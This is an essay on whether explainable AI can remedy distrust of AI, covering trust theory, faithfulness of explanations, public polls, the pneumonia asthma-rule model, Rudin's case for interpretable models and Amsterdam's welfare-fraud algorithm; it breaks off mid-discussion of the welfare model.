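# Explainable AI as an answer to uncertainty, unpredictability and lost trust

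## Why explanation is proposed as a remedy for distrust of AI

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that aims to give people reasons for the outputs of AI systems. The need arises because machine learning programs derive rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many of the resulting models are opaque, or "black boxes", which means that the people who need to judge them cannot follow how they turn inputs into outputs. Some researchers respond by building interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to see how they reach each output. Others keep the opaque model and afterwards use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation.

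Researchers often name trust as a main reason for working on explainable AI. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) points out that they seldom say how an explanation should produce trust. The connection needs spelling out because "people don't trust AI" can describe several different problems, and an explanation may help with one but not another.

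### Three problems with a loan model

Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans. The model takes in an applicant's income, debts, employment history and a few dozen other items, and estimates the chance that the applicant will default. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 20%. A loan officer opens a self-employed translator's application and sees an estimate of 23%.

The officer's immediate problem is uncertainty about whether this output is right. Waiting will not resolve that uncertainty. If the bank refuses the loan, the translator never gets the chance to repay it, so the bank's records will not show whether the refusal was wrong.

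The next application is from a self-employed plumber with the same income and half the debt. The model is unpredictable to the officer if she cannot tell what it will output for him. She then cannot advise customers on what to expect, and she may not notice when the model starts to produce odd outputs.

After a few refusals that nobody could justify, the officer and the applicants also lose trust. The officer starts to overrule the model out of habit, and applicants go to another bank.

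Uncertainty, unpredictability and lost trust can occur separately. A rule that refuses loans to everyone under 25 is completely predictable but often wrong. Users may be unable to predict the next output of a model with an excellent record. Loan officers can also trust a bad model for years while the bank keeps losing money.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for explanation has seven premises, most of which researchers can test.

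1. People distrust AI systems, or trust them blindly, largely because they cannot see why the systems produce their outputs. (Testable, by surveys and by experiments that vary how much people can see.)
2. An explanation can give them the model's actual reasons. (Testable, by changing the inputs that the explanation singles out and checking whether the output moves.)
3. People who have the reasons can catch errors. If the officer learns that the model counted a gap between invoices as unemployment, she can see that 23% is too high. (Testable, by counting the wrong outputs that people accept with and without explanations.)
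4. People who have the reasons can predict what the model will do next. (Testable, by asking them to.)
5. People who have the reasons can contest a decision. The translator can send in her accounts and ask for a second look. (Testable in part. One can count successful challenges, though a successful challenge does not prove that the original decision was wrong.)
6. People who can do these things will rely on the model where it is reliable and hold back where it is not. (Testable, by making the model better or worse and watching what they do.)
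7. Trust that follows reliability is the kind worth having. (A value judgement, which no experiment will settle.)

The last premise rules out the common shortcut of counting any rise in trust as a success. Jacovi and Miller rewrite the field's goal so that an explanation can succeed by increasing users' trust in a trustworthy model or reducing their trust in an untrustworthy one. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, likewise describes research that seeks to base trust on the system's trustworthiness. A bank that wants its staff to stop complaining has a different goal, which an explanation that exposed a bad model would defeat.

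### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Much of the vocabulary is older than today's models. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in the journal *Human Factors*, covered technology such as autopilots and the automated controllers in paper mills. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will further a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and the officer relies on the model when she signs the refusal. Trust inclines her to sign, but she might also sign because she has forty files left and no time, or decline because she is surer of her own judgement.

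Lee and See describe cases of both too much trust in automation and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. This is over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See argue that good design aims for calibration, where people's trust matches what the automation can do. Trust can also be too general. If the loan model is reliable for salaried applicants but not for freelancers, an officer should doubt its output only for freelancers.

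Jacovi, Miller and their two co-authors tie trust to a "contract", meaning whatever people are counting on the model to do, such as predicting defaults accurately or treating racial groups equally. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. The same model can be trustworthy on accuracy but not on equal treatment, so anyone who talks about trust in AI ought to name the contract. Trust also requires the person to perceive a risk. Someone who has nothing to lose from a wrong answer is not trusting the model, so Jacovi and his co-authors dismiss experiments that merely ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task.

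They also argue that trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that the trust would change if somebody made the model better or worse. If the officer trusts the loan model because its screens look professional, her trust is unwarranted. It may happen to match the model's quality, because a bank with a large budget may well buy both good screens and a good model. But if a recession changed who defaults and the model's accuracy collapsed, the screens would look the same and she would go on signing.

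This definition leads directly to an experiment. Researchers measure people's trust, alter the model by making it worse, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right, and then measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

Explanation is only one way to build trust. Jacovi and Miller compare a doctor who cites respectable studies with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. Patients can have good grounds to trust either. Similarly, a bank could publish its model's error rates for each type of applicant without explaining how the model works. This is a serious alternative to explanation, and for many purposes it takes less work, but the test cases have to resemble future cases. Explanation builds trust only in people who already have some idea of what sound reasoning on the task looks like. A customer who has no idea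 how credit scoring should work gains little even from a small decision tree, a model that consists of a few yes-or-no questions.

An explanation can help even when a model's overall accuracy is poor. Jacovi and Miller imagine a yes-or-no model that is right half the time, no better than a coin flip. If an explanation reveals that the errors fall mostly on one group of applicants, the officer using the model knows which outputs to believe, even though its accuracy has not changed.

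### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

This remedy assumes that the explanation accurately describes the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how closely it matches what the model actually did, from its plausibility, or how convincing it is to its reader. Researchers often conflate the two, but an explanation can have either without the other. A second program trained on human-written explanations will learn to produce similar text, but nothing in that training ties the text to the computation of the model being explained. Their worst case is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's reasoning.

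Readers cannot detect the fault by reading more carefully. As Jacovi and Goldberg note, if they understood the model well enough to check the explanation, they would not need one. Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model itself. A feature attribution, for example, scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. If the attribution for the translator puts most of the weight on her debts, the tester blanks out the debts and reruns the model. If the attribution is faithful, the estimate should change substantially, while blanking out the low-scoring items should hardly change it. The test assumes that each item contributes independently of the rest, which is doubtful in lending, where the effect of a given debt depends on the borrower's income.

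An explanation probably can't be strictly faithful to the model. If it is shorter than the model, it leaves something out, and on some inputs the omission will matter. Jacovi and Goldberg would prefer that researchers measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, instead of collecting more counterexamples showing that each method is imperfect.

They also describe an imaginary system that challenges the argument from premise 2 onwards. It explains a model's decisions about texts by highlighting random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve even though every explanation is false. So a measured improvement in people's decisions is not evidence that they have learned how the model works.

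### Simulatability

Simulatability measures how well someone who has an explanation can predict the model's output on other inputs. Suppose the officer studies explanations of last month's decisions and then predicts the model's decisions on 100 new applications. If she gets 80 right, and got only 60 right before she saw the explanations, they have raised her accuracy by 20 percentage points.

In a related procedure called forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg credit to Doshi-Velez and Kim, people see an input and its explanation and predict the output without access to the model. This is easier than predicting new cases because the explanation can give the answer away. For example, "debts too high" only accompanies a refusal. Predicting new cases is also closer to what the officer needs.

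Jacovi and Miller hold that people trust in order to anticipate what the other party will do. Simulatability measures whether people can predict what a model will do, but not whether they trust it or whether it is right. An officer could predict every verdict of a rule against people under 25 even if the rule were wrong and the officer did not trust it.

### Three views of what an explanation should be

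Advocates of explanation agree that reasons should be given and disagree about what a reason is.

Some want an account of internals, meaning a description of the computation the model actually performed. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin holds a demanding version of this view. She argues that developers should build interpretable models because post-hoc explanations of opaque ones may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg share her concern for faithfulness but warn that any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified. Researchers had made that claim about attention mechanisms, which weight the input words in a language-processing network, until later work cast doubt on it. An account of internals mainly serves engineers and auditors, who need to know what is wrong with a model and whether a repair has worked. It succeeds if it is faithful, even if nobody finds it reassuring.

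Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines, have more often wanted a user-facing rationale, which the person using the system can understand and act on. For the translator, this might be a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the output to change, such as that the model would have passed her if her debts had been €3,000 lower. These researchers judge an explanation by whether it helps people do better at their task. Jacovi and Goldberg cite an experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber that compared explanations by how much they helped people answer trivia questions, and later experiments have tested whether explanations stop people from accepting wrong advice.

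Regulators want disclosure, meaning information that a law or supervisor requires AI developers or users to give to affected people, authorities or the public. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which Jacovi and Miller use as a list of possible contracts, include requirements for thorough documentation, systems that outsiders can audit, and redress for people harmed by a system. Jacovi and Miller match these requirements with documents that developers already write, such as model cards, which report a model's measured performance, and datasheets, which describe the data behind it. Some laws also give individuals a right to an explanation. Disclosure succeeds if an outsider can use it to check whether a developer has met its obligations, or if the translator can use it to get a wrong refusal reversed.

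One document will rarely satisfy everybody. A complete account of a large model's arithmetic would be useless to the translator, who would be helped by a single sentence that omits nearly all of it.

### What the polls measure

The first premise is that people distrust AI because they cannot see how it works. Many polls show a lot of distrust, but they are much less clear about its cause.

In August 2026 a study by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing presence in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, while 9% were more excited than concerned. Nextory's *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, the first majority in that age group since Pew began asking. Concern is not quite the same as distrust, but YouGov (2026) asked about trust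 directly in a poll with *The Economist* on February 13–16. In that poll, 58% of Americans said they did not trust AI much or at all, and 35% gave a more trusting answer.

Other survey questions concern the people and institutions behind AI. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for Pew in February and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The Next Web (2026) reported that, in the same survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In November, 33% had confidence in tech leaders, fewer than for any other group in the survey, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026). YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a one-question poll from the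 same month, is also about the heads of major AI companies rather than their products.

Young Americans are even less trusting. CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine prominent figures in the industry to handle AI responsibly. unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭* (2026) reports that distrust ranged from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir.

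The longest international survey series comes from Edelman, a public relations firm. Axios' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* (2024) reports that trust in AI companies fell from 61% to 53% worldwide and from 50% to 35% in the United States between 2019 and 2024. Edelman's 2026 report covers technology companies more broadly. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that it found a further global drop of three percentage points in a year, but does not give the sample or the question.

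People have kept adopting AI even as their attitudes towards it have worsened. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the wording slightly in between. People can rely on a technology they don't trust, which the phrase "loss of trust" tends to obscure.

Several of the results suggest that much of the distrust has sources other than opacity. In Edelman's 2026 figures, trust in technology companies is about 30 points lower in the United States than in China, and the gap is wider for AI companies, even though neural networks are equally hard to understand in both countries. Jones attributes the Chinese figure to tight control of information and a limited free press.

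People's trust in a regulator also seems to follow their existing views of the country or bloc it represents. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports interviews with 13,696 adults in 12 countries, conducted between February and May. Among Peruvians with a favourable view of China, 57% trusted it to regulate AI effectively, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view. Such views will also affect how people receive a disclosure that reaches them through a regulator.

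The worries people name about AI tend to be about its consequences. In May 2026, the consultancy Veleonis and the pollster co/efficient asked 1,566 registered voters how AI could help or harm them, and 34% brought up job losses and 32% misinformation (Veleonis, *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust*, 2026). Veleonis sells advice on public opinion, so it has an interest in finding that AI companies need such advice. In the CNBC poll, 45% expected AI to harm their careers and 10% expected it to help. A faithful account of how a model works would not reassure somebody who expects it to take her job, and might well confirm her fear.

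*Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and traced it to a decades-old suspicion of companies, governments and the tech industry. He is not a neutral source, since it is easier for an AI company to blame a general suspicion of institutions than a fault in its products. But his explanation fits the polls better than the opacity of AI does.

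The best support for the first premise comes from healthcare. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June. They found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Respondents were least open to AI deciding on insurance claims, the item closest to the translator's loan. Most respondents wanted a human reviewer. They were asking for oversight and only indirectly for explanation, though a reviewer can do little to check a claim without seeing why the model flagged it.

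Who gives the explanation may matter as much as what it says. In Edelman's polling from late 2025, people were on average twice as likely to trust "someone like me" to tell the truth about AI as they were to trust a chief executive or government leader, according to Fortune (2025). A company that explains its own model starts at a disadvantage, even if the explanation is faithful. Some of the distrust may also be warranted in Jacovi and Miller's sense, and it would be a mistake to remove that distrust.

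### Questions for any particular case

The polls therefore mostly don't test the first premise. The other testable premises are about what happens when particular people deal with a particular system, and four questions help to judge such a case.

- What was in doubt? It might be a single output, the model's behaviour on the next input, or the good faith of whoever deployed it. An explanation of the translator's score cannot answer a doubt about the bank's motives.
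- Who received what explanation? An engineer with an account of internals and an applicant with one sentence of rationale are in very different positions, and sometimes the person whom the decision affects receives nothing.
- Was the explanation faithful? That calls for a test on the model, since the readers' satisfaction is evidence only of plausibility.
- Did people's reliance rest on better grounds afterwards? They may have relied on the system more, or less, or just as much as before. What counts is whether they accepted more of its right outputs and fewer of its wrong ones, and whether they would have noticed if it had got worse.

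## A pneumonia-risk model that people could read

In the mid-1990s, a US research project called Cost-Effective HealthCare set out to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Its researchers trained several kinds of model on patient records to predict who would die. The most accurate were neural networks, which are opaque. The researchers decided not to try them on patients after a less accurate but readable model turned out to contain a dangerous rule.

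### The asthma rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight of the project's models, using the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record listed 46 items, such as age, existing diseases and blood test results, and also showed whether the patient had died in hospital. About 11% of the patients had. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

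A model that predicts survival for everybody would be right 89% of the time on these patients, so plain accuracy is a poor guide. Cooper and his co-authors instead used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, then measured what share of them had died. When they selected about 30% of patients, that share was below 1.5% for all eight models. Whether they selected 10% of patients or 60%, the shares for the eight models stayed within one percentage point of each other.

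One of the eight was a rule learner, a program that produces if-then statements. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example that a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level is at low risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's datasets, the program also produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other patients. Caruana had worked on the original project, but neither of the 1990s papers mentions that rule.

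Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that asthmatics tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients like those who had survived only because hospitals admitted them.

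The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same records. They could have corrected it, for example by deleting the asthma variable or by retraining without asthmatic patients. But they worried about similar patterns they didn't know of. For instance, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then associate pregnancy with lower risk.

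They therefore chose logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each item by a weight and adds up the results. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight. However, its AUC on one dataset was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the neural network. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

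### Why test accuracy could not reveal the fault

Researchers usually check a model on held-out data, meaning cases not used in training. Here the held-out patients were a random 30% of the same database. The asthmatics among them had received the same intensive care and survived at the same high rate, so the asthma rule predicted their outcomes well. Deleting it would probably have lowered the test score. A larger sample of similar patients would only have confirmed the rule.

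The records show how often patients die with usual hospital treatment, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know how likely that patient would be to die at home. Cooper and his co-authors wrote that using their models for admissions requires assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption is false for asthmatics, and this can't be learned from a database of hospital patients only.

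A trial that randomly sent patients home or to hospital could have shown it, but Cooper and colleagues considered this unethical because some severely ill patients would go home. They proposed randomising the doctors instead, so that only some had access to a model.

In the slides of *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the unedited model is good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under usual care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, the model is trustworthy for the contract to predict deaths under usual care but not for the contract to guide treatment.

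### A model made of graphs

Caruana and his colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a newer kind of interpretable model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where

- y is the outcome, 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of death, p;
- g is the link function, which here converts the probability into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p));
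- β₀ is a baseline, the same for every patient;
- xⱼ is the patient's value for item j, such as an age of 45;
- fⱼ is a function that converts this value into a risk score, and a person can look at it as a graph;
- fᵢⱼ is a function of two items together, which a person can look at as a heat map.

Logistic regression is the special case in which every graph is a straight line and there are no pairs. In the newer model, the software builds each graph from many small decision trees, so the graph can take almost any shape. It fits the single items first, then ranks all possible pairs by how much they would improve the predictions, and keeps the best few. For pneumonia, it kept 10 of 1,035 pairs, which made 56 terms in all.

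The example patient is a 45-year-old man with asthma who is breathing fast. The baseline and age score below come from the paper. The other scores are invented, and we assume his remaining items add nothing.

| Term | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Baseline (a risk of about 10%) | −2.20 |
| Age 45 | −0.27 |
| Fast breathing | +0.40 |
| Asthma | −0.30 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.10 |
| Total | −2.27 |

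The model converts the total into a probability by computing 1 / (1 + e^2.27), which is 9.4%. This is slightly below the average risk. By adding up the other terms, a reader can see that his risk would be above average without the asthma term.

The model computes its predictions from the scores, so an explanation that shows them is faithful to the model. This kind of model was also no less accurate than opaque ones in the two comparisons that Caruana and colleagues ran, one on pneumonia and one on whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC of each model. Random forests and LogitBoost are the opaque models, and both combine many decision trees.

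| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single items only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The comparison did not include a neural network, but Caruana and his co-authors recall that the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which would put the networks roughly level with the additive model.

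Microsoft Research developed a version of these models called the explainable boosting machine, which is available in a free software package (*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, 2025). The city of Amsterdam has used one to look for welfare fraud.

### Finding and editing the asthma term

A clinician can go through the pneumonia model's graphs one at a time. The asthma graph shows a lower risk score for patients with asthma, which any doctor would question. The clinician can then set the term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. For the man above, setting it to zero raises his predicted risk from 9.4% to 12.2%, and redrawing it at +0.30 raises it to 15.8%. The software centres every graph so that its average score across the training patients is zero, so removing one does not push predictions up or down overall.

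The clinician has to judge the right value for the redrawn graph, because it cannot be found in the records. Caruana and his colleagues also worked only from old records. They showed that a person can find and repair the fault, but did not test whether doctors make better decisions with the repaired model.

The graphs revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and his colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care. In the conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana writes that the 1990s neural network had probably also learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule learner had produced no rules about those conditions.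 If he is right, fixing the asthma problem would not have been enough to make the network trustworthy.

The graph for heart rate exposed a fault in the data. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded value in that range. The database recorded both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero.

### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) favors interpretable models for decisions such as bail and medical treatment. She argues that no post-hoc explanation is perfectly faithful to the model, so readers cannot know when to believe one. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and readers cannot tell which cases those are.

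An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The approximation could therefore have predicted the scores without showing how COMPAS calculated them.

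She adds that opaque models are hard to combine with outside knowledge. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who does not know this cannot adjust for it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, over half of all questionnaires will contain an error.

These drawbacks might be worth accepting if opaque models were much more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that more interpretable models must be less accurate. She finds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on well-prepared tabular data with meaningful variables. A three-rule model that used only age and the number of past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

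Interpretability can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Her team improved performance much more by reading the models to find and fix errors in the data. She accepted that some high-stakes tasks might require an opaque model, but had not come across one.

### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

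If making a pneumonia model interpretable reduces its accuracy, some patients will receive worse care. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, built 11 models from a later set of 2,287 patients, and a neural network performed best. They argued that for a disease this common and costly, even a small gain in accuracy is likely to improve care significantly, so researchers should seek the most accurate model possible. But their comparison predates the additive models that Caruana used, so it cannot show that a readable model would have been less accurate.

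More recent comparisons mostly support Rudin, provided that developers choose the right readable model. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested models on 40 datasets. Explainable boosting machines had the highest average AUC, 0.9188, followed by LightGBM at 0.9174 and XGBoost at 0.9168, two opaque models that each add up many decision trees. The lead seems to come from the 16 artificial datasets, since the averages imply that the opaque models were level or ahead by about 0.001 on the 24 real ones. Two more compact models, which people could read quickly, scored slightly lower, 0.8 and 1.4 percentage points behind the explainable boosting machines.

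The simplest models can perform far worse than complex ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives every category equal weight. On one dataset, XGBoost scored 0.974 and logistic regression 0.358. A decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.932, so most of that gap came from logistic regression's restriction to straight-line relationships. On another dataset, though, XGBoost scored 0.638 and the tree only 0.448. Rudin's claim that simple models such as logistic regression usually perform about as well as complex ones therefore depends heavily on how well the data have been prepared.

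*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 methods across 216 real datasets and finds large differences among readable models too. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting quantities. Methods designed to produce very sparse models took significantly longer to train.

A readable model can often be about as accurate as a more complex one because many different models fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call these models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The larger the set, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can read. For example, one of the eight pneumonia models of 1997 used nine variables and ten parameters, while the neural network had about 600 parameters, yet their error rates were within a percentage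 point of each other.

Equally accurate models can still treat individual patients differently. Cooper and colleagues had five of their models each pick the 40% of patients most likely to survive. Between them, the models picked 53 patients who died. Of those patients, 21 were picked by only one model and seven by all five. A hospital can't choose between these models on accuracy alone, which strengthens the case for choosing one that doctors can inspect.

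### The limits of readability

Even a fully readable model shows associations, not causes. Caruana and his colleagues warn that adding or removing items and retraining the model can change the graphs of the remaining items. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) argues that if a missing variable closely correlated with asthma were added to the data, the retrained model would probably show asthma raising the risk. The man's score of −0.30 therefore describes the model accurately but gives a misleading picture of his disease.

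Someone must also know enough about the subject to recognize a bad rule. Asthma was an easy case because the rule contradicted what every doctor knows. The pneumonia model also shows small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and his co-authors suggest that retirement and changes in insurance may explain the first, but they are unsure whether the second is real. In a field with less established knowledge, most of the graphs might be this hard to judge. A readable form also doesn't guarantee that people will find a model easier to understand. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy decisions in which interpretable models had no inherent advantage in explainability.

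The readmission model also has over 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to check, so Caruana and his colleagues show the six that add most to a patient's risk. The model gave one patient a 93% chance of readmission, which requires a risk score nearly 5 above the baseline. The six terms shown for that patient add about 1.5, so they leave out more than two thirds of the increase, although the full set of terms gives the score exactly.

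Additive models also need a fixed list of items that each mean something separately, such as age or heart rate. A large language model works on text, where the effect of one word may depend on hundreds of others, so a collection of one- and two-item graphs cannot replace it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) says that today's successful models often perform well because of opaque internal representations. It also describes how a 2016 programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, brought post-hoc methods into the mainstream and made interpretable designs something of an afterthought. A hospital with a table of patient records can follow Rudin's advice, but one that wants a language model has no readable equivalent to choose.

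## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed a readable model, Smart Check, to flag welfare applications for closer review. It was an explainable boosting machine, the same kind of additive model as the pneumonia model described above. Many of the people it would score already distrusted such systems, because Dutch authorities had used two others without letting outsiders see how they worked.

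### The childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began to use a "risk classification model" to choose which claims for childcare benefits to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes it as a black box that changed its own workings as it learned from experience. The model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave higher risk scores to applicants without it. The civil servants who used the scores could not see how the model had produced them.

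When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and asked them for more evidence. Parents who asked what was missing often got no answer. A missing signature could lead to a demand to repay a large sum at once, and some families lost their homes. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

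Amnesty International blames harsh rules and a bad incentive as well as the model's opacity. The tax authorities had to seize enough money from alleged fraudsters to fund the search for fraud. Officials who could read the model might have objected to the citizenship input, but they would still have had to apply the same rules to a parent who forgot to sign a form.

### The SyRI judgment

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a national system that linked government files to find possible benefit and tax fraud. Civil society groups sued, and in February 2020 The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

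In court the State outlined SyRI's method. Officials drew up a list of risk indicators. One might be that two people who lived together had registered at different addresses. A person got points for each indicator that applied, with more points for rarer ones, and anyone whose total reached a cut-off became a potential hit. The State called the method a simple decision tree but would not disclose the indicators or the model, arguing that citizens could then adjust their behaviour. The judges therefore could not check this description. If it was accurate, SyRI was simple enough for a person to read and opaque only because the State kept it secret.

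The court found the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". It did not see how people could defend themselves against a risk report without knowing how the system had produced it, and the State could keep a report for two years without telling them it existed. The judges also worried about discrimination, because the State had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts and the system might have linked fraud with poverty or a migration background. Outsiders could not tell whether the State had dealt with that risk. A human check for false positives did not reassure the court, because officials kept the final selection method secret too.

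The Hague District Court accepted that combating fraud was a compelling purpose, and held that using risk profiles does not in itself violate the Convention. It also allowed that other legal safeguards could make up for a lack of insight into the model. A city that disclosed its model and tested it for discrimination might therefore meet most of the court's objections. Human Rights Watch (2020) drew a broader conclusion from the judgment, that people who need social security are holders of rights and "not suspects to be constantly surveilled".

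### A readable model with 15 inputs

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each welfare application and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the applicant at home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures that Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, gave the journalists. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, flag fewer people and be right about a larger share of them. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents in debt collection.

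City officials knew about the earlier scandals, and Bodaar said they wanted to show residents that "we do good and we do fair". They chose an explainable model over more opaque alternatives. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register (a public list of government algorithms), the city wrote that the model would make clear which data had led to a flag. One enforcement employee would check the flag, a second would investigate, and a member of another department would make the decision. The city also planned to train staff against "automation bias", or over-reliance on the model. The entry does not mention giving the applicant an explanation.

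That gap matters because applicants are well placed to spot errors in their own data. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital-rights group, gives the example of someone whose assets were once too high to qualify for benefits but no longer are. If the city has not updated its records, an explanation that mentions her assets would let her correct the error.

The model calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. They also tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that can act as proxies for ethnicity.

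The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in this data. City staff had labelled more than half of the cases as worth investigating, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The labels also depended on personal judgement, so the model could have learned any prejudice the staff had.

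### Consultation and objections

The city sought advice from its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all of them approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents benefit recipients, opposed it. City employees first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and its members persuaded them to use fewer inputs and to drop age. The council still objected, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end.

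The council called the model disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, if caseworkers flag 7% of applicants and catch every fraud, more than half of the people they flag have still not committed fraud. But the city was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt later, so investigations might find problems in more than 3% of applications.

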